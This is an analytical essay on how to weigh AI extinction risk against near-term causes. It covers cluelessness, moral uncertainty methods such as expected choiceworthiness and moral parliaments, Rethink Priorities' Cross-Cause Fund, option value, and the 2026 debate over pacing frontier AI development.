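Suppose a funder expects 10¹⁶ future people and is considering spending $1 billion on AI safety. On one estimate, the spending would lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, saving 100 billion lives in expectation. On another, it would raise the probability by 1 in a million, losing 10 billion lives in expectation, for example because research on controlling AI makes it more useful and speeds up its development. The funder can't say which estimate is right. Spending the money on bednets instead would save 250,000 people in the near term, so AI safety is far better than bednets on the first estimate and far worse on the second. Under the maximality rule, neither is better overall.

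A larger future doesn't help, because it multiplies the possible harm as well as the possible benefit. But if the funder were sure that the spending lowers the risk, AI safety would beat those near-term benefits even with a reduction of only 3 in 100 billion. So whether the two are comparable depends much more on the direction of the effect than on its size.

If funding work on AI risk and funding bednets are incomparable, a funder could reasonably choose either, since the long-run effects of bednets are also unclear. Cluelessness therefore counts against the claim that AI *must* come first, even for the next dollar, but not against choosing to put it first. *Cluelessness and rational choice* (Herlitz, 2019) argues that people in this situation needn't become sceptics, but should accept that their wish to do the most good only partly determines what they ought to do. A government that considers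 only the interests of people alive today avoids most of the problem, because it isn't adding up consequences over millions of years.

Greaves and MacAskill deny that cluelessness defeats strong longtermism. They accept that AI safety work is very uncertain, but think it would be too pessimistic to call it no more likely to succeed than to backfire. They also consider the objection that people today may be overlooking something crucial, much as medieval longtermists might have tried to improve the future by spreading Christianity, perhaps violently. They answer that people can include "everything I haven't thought of" as a possibility, and still have to choose using what they know.

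Greaves and MacAskill say that even if someone has imprecise credences, no reasonable set of probabilities would include one that implies AI safety spending saves just 0.001 lives per $100, a figure at which it loses their comparison. They are more confident that this figure is unreasonable as a single best guess.

Greaves and MacAskill also deny that aversion to ambiguity favours bednets. Suppose you will win $100 if someone draws a red ball from Ellsberg's unknown urn, and you may add a $100 bet on black. If you bet on the same draw, you are certain to get $100. If you bet on the urn with the known mix, your total remains uncertain. The bet that is more ambiguous on its own therefore leaves you with less ambiguity overall. Similarly, someone who cares about how the world turns out should ask whether safety work makes the fate of humanity more ambiguous. It may not, even if nobody knows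 how much difference the work makes. Greaves and MacAskill add that aversion to ambiguity is irrational, though some philosophers disagree.

Their reply on ambiguity is convincing, but their reply on imprecise credences addresses the wrong worry. Anyone who estimates 0.001 lives per $100 still assumes that the work does some good, whereas the problem in complex cluelessness is that the work may do harm. That possibility is fairly easy to dismiss for asteroid detection. It is harder to dismiss for AI policy, where Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI development is likely to *increase* existential risk, and the supporters of a treaty think only a halt can reduce it enough.

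## Uncertainty about what matters morally

Two funders can agree on every probability and still rank AI risk differently because they disagree about whose lives count or what people owe each other, a disagreement that better forecasts won't resolve.

Suppose a foundation has $10 billion. Spending it on health would save 2.5 million people, as in the earlier example. This time, the alternative is a weaker AI safety programme that lowers the probability of extinction by only one in a million. In expectation, the programme would save about 8,200 living people and, if the foundation expects 10¹⁶ future people, 10 billion future lives as well.

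### Where extinction ranks on different views

On the **total view**, an outcome is as good as the sum of everyone's well-being, whenever they live. The AI programme then does about 4,000 times as much good as the health spending, so preventing extinction from AI comes first unless some other extinction risk is cheaper to reduce. The best-known objection is that the total view implies what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. On this view, however large and happy a population is, a big enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better.

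On the **average view**, what matters is the average well-being of everyone who ever lives, so the number of future people has no value in itself. Extinction might still be bad. Greaves and Ord (2017) point out in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* that living standards have risen over the centuries, so more generations at today's level would raise the average.

**Person-affecting views** hold that improving people's lives is good, but creating new happy people is neutral. On one version, only people who already exist count. The health spending then saves 2.5 million lives, compared with 8,200 for the AI programme. Someone with this view could still put AI first, but only if they thought the programme was about 300 times more effective than estimated.

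To negative utilitarians, who think that only suffering counts, preventing extinction can look harmful, because extinction would end all human suffering. A milder view counts happiness too but gives suffering extra weight. If an average future life contained ten units of happiness and two of suffering, adding such lives would be good unless suffering counted more than five times as much as happiness. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, cites a 2019 survey of effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as they can with their money or careers) in which a quarter of the utilitarians leaned towards negative utilitarianism. AI could still be the top priority for negative utilitarians, but they would mainly try to prevent futures full of suffering, whether or not humanity survived in them.

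A related position, the Asymmetry, is that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one isn't good. It seems to favour extinction too, since any long future will include some miserable lives. But Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* draws on an earlier argument that the Asymmetry doesn't support anti-natalism, the view that people shouldn't have children.

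For a Kantian, morality means following universal rules that respect the rights of rational beings, and the duty not to harm people is much stronger than the duty to help them. On this view, nobody has a right to come into existence, so the 10 billion future lives count for much less. But a company that risks killing everyone wrongs billions of people who never agreed to the risk. Stopping it might be a regulator's most urgent task, even if charities had no special duty to fund safety research. An egalitarian would give priority to the people who are worst off, and would probably choose the health spending.

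A government may also have special duties to its citizens. In the United States, with 330 million people, the AI programme would save 330 citizens in expectation. At the $7 million per life that Shulman and Thornley used, saving them is worth $2.3 billion, much less than the programme costs. The benefit to citizens would exceed the cost if the programme lowered the risk by slightly more than four in a million. Bednets in other countries would save almost no Americans, so a state that owed nothing to foreigners would reject both options.

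Preventing extinction from AI therefore clearly ranks first only on the total view and similar views. On most other views, it could still rank first, depending on how effective the spending is or who is deciding.

### Acting without knowing which view is right

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) compares several methods for handling moral uncertainty using the example of Kira, who is ordering dinner. She would enjoy the pork pie most, then the linguine with clams, then the lentil curry. She thinks there is a 40% chance that only human welfare matters, a 30% chance that pigs matter too but clams don't, a 10% chance that all animals matter, and a 20% chance that eating pork is always wrong.

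If Kira follows the most likely view, she orders the pork pie, although she is 60% sure that this is wrong. If she chooses the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the clams, which have a 50% chance of being permissible. Both rules ignore how much is at stake. Skipping the pork pie loses Kira a little enjoyment if only humans matter, but ordering it is a serious wrong if one of the other views is right.

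Following the likeliest view also gives answers that depend on how people count views. Suppose someone is 90% sure that some form of utilitarianism is true, but divides that credence equally among ten versions. If their other 10% is in egoism, the view that people should pursue only their own interests, then egoism is their likeliest view, since each version of utilitarianism gets only 9%. Under this rule, they should follow egoism. Gustafsson, who had defended the rule with Olle Torpman, later raised a further problem that appears when people make several choices in sequence.

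MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend a method that does include the stakes, **maximising expected choiceworthiness**. Let *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on be a person's credences in each view, and *V*₁, *V*₂ and so on the value of an option according to that view. The best option is the one with the highest

*c*₁*V*₁ + *c*₂*V*₂ + *c*₃*V*₃ + …

This is expected value applied to moral views instead of outcomes. Kira would probably order the lentils, since ordering them isn't seriously wrong under any view.

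### How a 1% credence can decide everything

Suppose the foundation is 99% confident that only people alive today count and 1% confident in the total view. The table shows how many lives each option saves in expectation.

| | Credence | Health spending | AI programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today count | 99% | 2.5 million | 8,200 |
| Total view | 1% | 2.5 million | 10 billion |
| **Weighted by credence** | | **2.5 million** | **100 million** |

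The foundation is 99% sure that the AI programme does about 300 times less good than the health spending, yet the method favours the AI programme by 40 to 1. The health spending wins only if the credence in the total view is below about 1 in 4,000. This swamping problem resembles fanaticism, except that the small probability belongs to a moral view instead of an outcome. The result still depends on the number of future people. If there are 10¹⁴, a 1% credence in the total view adds only a million lives, and the health spending wins.

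Greaves and Ord show that swamping is common in population ethics. They compare a safe policy with a risky one that makes the present generation slightly better off but increases the chance of extinction. As the possible future population grows, the safe policy's advantage on the total view grows without limit, while the risky policy's advantage on the average view, person-affecting views and several others stays within a fixed limit. So a large enough future will make the total view decisive for anyone with nonzero credence in it, however low.

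In their more realistic example, humanity lasts another million years with seven billion people per century. If everyone alive sacrifices 0.1% of their lifetime well-being, the risk of extinction falls by 1 in 100,000. This gives up as much well-being as seven million lives contain and saves 700 million future lives in expectation. The net gain on the total view is 99 times the loss on a person-affecting view, so a credence of about 1% in the total view is enough to justify the sacrifice.

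Critical-level views hold that an extra person makes the world better only if their well-being is above some level, which may be higher than the point at which life becomes worth living. The total view does not swamp these views, because the stakes on both grow with the population. If the people in a large future fell below the critical level, the size of that future would be a reason *against* preventing extinction.

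Greaves and Ord doubt that any other serious view avoids being swamped, but views focused on suffering can, because a larger future also contains more suffering. If the foundation moves one percentage point of its credence to a view on which the average future life is as bad as it is good on the total view, the 10 billion lives cancel out and the health spending is the better choice. If it moves two points, preventing extinction does harm in expectation. Anyone who lets the total view decide because its stakes are so large must therefore consider every other view with equally large stakes, and the answer may depend on which of two small credences is slightly larger.

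### Giving each view an equal say

The foundation's calculation assumes that saving a life is worth the same on both views. Greaves and Ord use a simple case to show why such comparisons are difficult. World A has four people with a well-being of 50 each, and World B has 16 people with 25 each. A is better by 25 on the average view, and B is better by 200 on the total view. If we give the two views equal credence, B seems better overall. But nothing in the average view determines the size of its units, and if we multiply its numbers by a million, A is better overall.

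One response is to **normalise** the views, or rescale their values so that each view has the same influence. The simplest version scores each view's best option 1 and its worst 0. Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer to equalise the variance, a measure of how widely a view's values are spread. Under the simple version, the health spending scores 0.99 and the AI programme 0.01, so swamping disappears. But with only two options, this version also ignores the stakes, because it amounts to a majority vote.

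Normalising can also make a choice depend on options that nobody would take. Suppose the foundation has 60% credence in the total view and 40% in the view that only living people count. The AI programme wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Now add a reckless experiment that helps nobody and raises the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000. It is so bad on the total view that the gap between the other two options shrinks to about 1% of the scale. The health spending now wins by 0.99 to 0.70. To avoid this, the foundation could normalise over all possible options, but those are hard to define. According to Greaves and Ord, swamping can still happen under some forms of normalisation.

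### A parliament of moral views

Newberry and Ord prefer a method based on bargaining, which develops a suggestion Bostrom made in 2006. A person imagines a parliament where each moral view has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates negotiate, trade votes and propose compromises, believing that a lottery will decide the outcome and that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. This gives even a large majority a reason to make concessions. The person actually chooses the option with the most votes, so an option with very little support can't win by luck.

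In the foundation's parliament, one delegate in a hundred represents the total view. If nobody compromises, that delegate has a 1% chance of sending all $10 billion to AI safety. If each cause funds its best projects first, the delegate would rather have $100 million for certain, and the other 99 would rather give up their weakest $100 million of health projects than risk losing everything. AI safety therefore gets about 1% of the money. The parliament avoids swamping because raising the number of future people from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁴ wouldn't give the total view any more delegates.

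Majority voting among the delegates can make Kira's choices circular. Suppose she has equal credence in three views. The first ranks three options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

A parliament that makes decisions one at a time can also make a series of choices that every view considers worse than another series. It could avoid this by settling all of a person's lifetime decisions at once, but nobody could work out the result. What the parliament decides also depends on its voting rules, and Newberry and Ord admit that finding the right ones may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

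### Principle or convenience?

Someone who dislikes being told to fund AI safety could choose normalisation or bargaining simply because it gives a more comfortable answer. One test is whether they would use the same method elsewhere. If they think Kira should skip the pork because pigs *might* matter a great deal, they already let high stakes make up for a low credence, so they can't object to the AI programme just because it relies on an unlikely moral view.

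They also need to explain why moral uncertainty differs from uncertainty about facts. A 1% credence that 10¹⁶ future people matter adds 100 million lives to the calculation, and so does a 1% chance that those people will exist, if they certainly matter. The usual explanation is that moral views have no common scale. This is a strong reply when one of the views is Kantian, but it is much weaker here, because the total view and the person-affecting view agree about the value of saving someone alive today, which gives them a natural common unit.

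Greaves and Ord accept that swamping is sometimes a good reason to reject a method. A tiny credence that setting cats on fire is wonderful shouldn't govern anyone's life, however much value that view assigns to it. But they think reducing extinction risk is more like insuring a house. They argue that, given the state of the debate, an honest person's credence in the total view should probably be at least 1%, and that most people already believe extinction would be very bad. They add that it isn't unreasonable to reject expected choiceworthiness because of swamping, but anyone who does so needs an alternative.

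People can avoid swamping on principle, for example by holding that each view should have influence in proportion to its credibility. That idea has nothing to do with AI, and they can hold it while accepting the circular choices or the sensitivity to irrelevant options that come with it. But they have to keep the method even when they dislike the result, such as when it gives only a tiny share of the budget to a view on which their own conduct is monstrous.

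### Dividing a budget among worldviews

Coefficient Giving's approach resembles the parliament but is less formal. Karnofsky explained the idea in *Worldview Diversification* (2016), when the organisation was still the Open Philanthropy Project. Some people think chickens have essentially no moral significance, while others think they matter at least 1–10% as much as humans, and the ranking of causes can depend on who is right. Karnofsky proposed putting significant resources behind each worldview that the organisation found highly plausible.

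Coefficient Giving now divides its money among four such worldviews, generally according to how credible it finds each one. It accepts that this won't do the most good by any single standard. It also notes that philanthropists have less reason than investors to spread their money, because they can't go bankrupt in the same way and can take more risk.

Coefficient Giving says it has no precise formula for the split, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a large AI budget comes from confidence in the worldview or from the quality of the projects. Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool makes such choices explicit. It lets users choose worldviews, give each a number of delegates and see how different methods would divide money among 19 made-up projects. The team used the 2019 survey to build a parliament that resembled the effective altruism community and was about two-thirds utilitarian.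 It then divided a budget among nine of the projects, three each in global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk.

| Method | Where the money went |
|---|---|
| Follow the likeliest view | Mostly catastrophic risks |
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | AI safety and shrimp welfare |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | Several causes, but little for standard global health |
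| Each view spends its own share, with or without bargaining | The widest spread of projects |

The same moral views can therefore make AI a top priority or one cause among many, depending on how people combine them. Like future people, shrimp are so numerous that they can dominate a calculation. Even a modest credence in their moral importance can shift a large share of a budget to them.

But these results depend on invented numbers as well as on the method. One project, the Cassandra Fund, would raise public awareness of existential threats. In a parliament that represented all the tool's worldviews equally, it did badly until the team multiplied its assumed benefits by ten. It then did well under expected choiceworthiness and bargaining, but still not under approval voting.

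Rethink Priorities (2026) has since used the approach to allocate real money. Its Cross-Cause Fund, which opened in May 2026, scored eight charitable funds under 14 worldviews and combined the scores using nine methods. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes a newer version with six methods. Since the team doesn't know which method is right, it gives each one a credence too and averages the resulting budgets. Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first round distributed more than $700,000.

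When the fund opened, one commenter questioned giving 46% of the money to animal welfare at a time of rapid AI progress. Marcus Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, replied that the model already cut the value of all work outside AI safety by 40% to allow for AI's effects. He said raising the cut to 90% wouldn't move much more money to AI safety, partly because of diminishing returns and partly because some of the worldviews discount long shots. Five of the 14 worldviews, which together hold 30% of the credence, also give no weight to anything more than 100 years away. A member of the team explained that the funds that reduce catastrophic risks get enormous scores if a worldview gives any real weight to effects more than 500 years away.

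The fund is the clearest example of a budget that gives the far future substantial weight without letting it determine the whole allocation. Davis (2025) had already argued in *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments* that the philosophical evidence is too weak to justify much confidence that any one cause is best. Yet the model covers only part of the moral disagreement. It reduces every view to a score for each fund, which suits people who want to maximise welfare but not people who think mainly in terms of rights or duties. Rethink Priorities describes its versions of rights- and duty-based views as proxies for what those views would recommend, and it has not yet included virtue ethics.

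## Keeping options open

People who aren't sure which moral view is right, or how dangerous AI is, may know more in a few years. Until then, they have a reason to avoid choices they couldn't reverse. Economists call the extra value of keeping later choices open **option value**.

### When waiting beats acting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness that nobody could restore afterwards. If people preserve it, they can still develop it after learning that it isn't worth much, but they can't undo development after learning that it was precious. Preserving it is therefore worth something extra, even to people who don't mind risk. Claude Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) uses the example of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that planners who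 replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible choices too often.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, says keeping options open has extra value when people are uncertain, the choice is irreversible, and they can learn more before making it. The rule is most reliable for all-or-nothing choices. When people are choosing how much to build, the prospect of learning more doesn't always favour building less.

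Suppose an irreversible policy costs 10 and would avert a loss of 100, but there is only a 30% chance that the danger is real. Acting now is worth 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20. A government that waits until it knows whether the danger is real pays the 10 only if it is, for a net gain of 90. If the harm can't strike in the meantime, waiting is worth 0.3 × 90 = 27. The extra 7 is what the government saves, on average, by not paying to avert a danger that doesn't exist.

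Let *q* be the chance that a real danger strikes before the government learns about it. Waiting is then worth 27 × (1 − *q*), which is more than 20 only if *q* is below about 26%. The table shows how changing one assumption affects that limit.

| Policy | Value of acting now | Value of waiting if harm can't strike early | Waiting is better if the chance of early harm is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 10, averts a loss of 100 | 20 | 27 | 26% |
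| Same, but the government can recover half the cost | 23.5 | 27 | 13% |
| Costs 25 instead of 10 | 5 | 22.5 | 78% |
| Averts a loss of 10,000 instead of 100 | 2,990 | 2,997 | 0.2% |

It is often worth postponing expensive, permanent policies, but a government should start sooner on policies it can partly undo. When the stakes are very high, there is almost no room to wait. Anyone who wants to learn more before acting on an extinction risk therefore has to be very confident that extinction won't happen first.

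### Survival keeps choices open

Bostrom applied this reasoning to extinction in 2013. He argued that people today may be badly wrong about what makes a future good, so we should value preserving humanity's ability to find out and to steer towards a good future. If humanity survives, later generations could still decide to end it, but nobody can reverse an extinction. Even people who doubt that future lives add value therefore have some reason to keep the choice open.

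The strength of this reason depends on what future people would do with the choice. Suppose a long future is equally likely to be worth 100 or −100. If nobody could change its course, survival would be worth nothing on average. But suppose that in the bad case there is a chance *u* that people notice the problem and raise the value to zero. Survival is then worth 50 − 50 × (1 − *u*) = 50*u* on average, which is 40 if *u* is 80% and 5 if it is 10%. If the bad future were worth −200 instead, survival would have positive value on average only if *u* were above 50%. Someone who thinks mainly about preventing suffering can therefore accept Bostrom's point about options without thinking survival is worth the risk.

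There are reasons to doubt that *u* is high. Future people may be mistaken about what is good or not care about it, and MacAskill and Assadi add in *Beyond Existential Risk* that earlier generations' decisions may leave them unable to act on it. Survival under a permanent tyranny would leave very few options open. To protect later choices, MacAskill and Assadi suggest measures such as putting reauthorisation clauses in major treaties and temporarily banning countries and companies from acquiring resources in space. These measures would make survival worth more without preventing any deaths.

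### Committing everything to one risk

A society that moved all its effort to AI risk would also lose options. It could easily redirect next year's grants, but it might need many years to rebuild a research group it had disbanded or a vaccination network it had closed. If evidence later showed that AI was less dangerous than people had thought, or that a pandemic was more likely, the society would have nobody ready to deal with the larger problem. The same reasoning counts against neglecting AI, since training a generation of safety researchers also takes a long time.

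The need to keep options open is a reason to maintain a core of skilled people in each important field. That rules out spending the whole budget on one risk, but it still allows spending most of it that way. A government could give 90% of a budget to AI and maintain several other fields with the remaining 10%. Saving money for later also preserves options, but it only suits funders who think the worst dangers are some years away.

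### Adopting a risky technology gradually

Building AI can be irreversible too. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a technology that makes many sectors of the economy more productive but may turn out to have harmful uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it can't go back. Because of this, and because society learns about the danger over time, the best plan is usually to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up as the worry fades.

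Acemoglu and Lensman also find that if a technology's potential damage is large and proportional to its productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it *more slowly*, because the harm it can do also grows faster. Unregulated companies adopt it too fast when other people bear some of the damage. According to Quartz, the best remedy may be a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions on its use in particular sectors.

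The model is about misuse across an economy, so it fits extinction only loosely. How people learn also matters. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* presents the economist Joshua Gans's argument that the case for a pause depends on learning about harms during it. If people find out what AI does mainly by using it, faster adoption may be better, especially if adoption is reversible. That argument is persuasive for a customer service chatbot, which a company can switch off, but not for a system that might permanently escape human control.

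In the earlier example, waiting is never better than acting at once if the government learns nothing in the meantime. Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, gives much the same reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for having changed his mind about slowing down AI development. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

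### The 2026 proposals to slow AI development

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that society "may need the option to buy time". No company or country wants to slow down alone, and the signatories said the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not call for a slowdown now.

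This is almost entirely a request to keep an option open, so people with very different views could support it. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collects statements from people who signed the letter. Dean Ball of OpenAI didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent not to plan for one. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, thought companies were already in a deadly race and had to coordinate to survive it.

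Amodei (2026) went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies. The government could block dangerous training or releases. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei still opposes a full pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

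These waits would gain less time than they seem to. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, generously assuming that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
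| 60–90 day wait | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The model also implies that the six-week training delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks that estimate is slightly too low. All the figures are very uncertain, but if they are roughly right, the 60–90 day wait gives researchers far less than the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. In Gan's scenario, two extra months of safety research would reduce the danger by less than half. The wait may be more valuable as practice for a longer one.

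### Too much, too little, or the wrong people

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that powerful companies shape the rules to suit themselves. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his argument that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of assessments and audits, while the many businesses that make small custom models can't. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, favours regulation but doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to slow.

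Both objections apply more to how the law is written than to whether there should be one. Amodei's waiting period would apply only to frontier models, so it would hardly affect a small company's custom model. But a start-up trying to reach the frontier would bear the full burden of the rules. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and alter. A government could answer part of Karpf's concern by setting the pace itself instead of adopting a company's plan.

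In September, Sacks had already suggested using product liability to discipline AI companies instead of a system of government approval, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Liability gives companies a good reason to prevent ordinary harms, but it works poorly for the worst ones, because a company can't pay out more than it owns and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction.

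Delaying advanced AI would also delay any cures it brings. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If advanced AI would prevent a third of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, a two-month delay would lead to about 3.3 million deaths. To save as many of the 8.2 billion people now alive, the delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by 0.04 percentage points. A ten-year delay would lead to about 200 million deaths and would have to lower the chance by 2.4 points. Someone who puts the whole risk at 1% and counts only people alive today should reject the ten-year delay but might well accept the two-month one.

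Other critics think the proposals are far too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose comments Mowshowitz reprints, said the July statement played down the danger. He said experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% or a greater than 90% chance of destroying civilisation, and that officials would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed similarly about its safety. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one.

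Amodei rejects a pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply that an American slowdown would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. That may reduce the problem, but it does not guarantee that China would stay behind for years.

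### Measures that suit many views

People who disagree about pausing AI development can still agree on measures that cost little and produce information. *Monitoring* means tracking what companies are training and what their systems do. *Evaluation* means testing models for dangerous abilities before and after release. *Emergency capacity* means being able to stop a system, restore damaged services or produce a vaccine quickly. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal to make companies pause when tests reveal a danger, cites a survey of 51 experts. In the survey, 98% agreed that companies developing AGI should test for dangerous abilities, and 93% thought companies should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous ones.

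The earlier example shows the value of these measures. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a real danger would strike before the government learned about it. Waiting is then worth only 16.2, while the irreversible policy is worth 20, so the government should pay for the policy now. But if spending 1 on monitoring and emergency capacity cut the chance of early harm to 10%, waiting would be worth 24.3 − 1 = 23.3. That is more than the policy is worth, and the government would not yet have to decide whether the danger was real.

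People who doubt the danger can support testing because it might show that the fears are exaggerated, and people who worry about present harms can use the same monitoring to catch cyberattacks and fraud. These measures therefore come close to meeting Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for policies that help even if the risk of extinction is negligible. They need only marginal priority and far less money than Jones's budgets. Robust decision rules often favour such measures for similar reasons. Even Lifland, who wants a pause, supports Amodei's proposals for risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies.

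Agreeing on these measures makes the dispute over dominance less urgent, because governments can put off some of the most expensive and permanent choices. But somebody still has to decide which test results would justify stopping a company, and someone who puts the risk at 50% will want to stop it on much weaker evidence than someone who puts it at 1%. Lifland thinks such contested judgements are unavoidable at present. The tests may also miss the danger. A Google DeepMind researcher who signed the July statement pointed out that people can check whether an AI system behaves well now, but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters. If the chance of early harm is above 26% and monitoring can't reduce it, the government in the example should adopt the irreversible policy without waiting.
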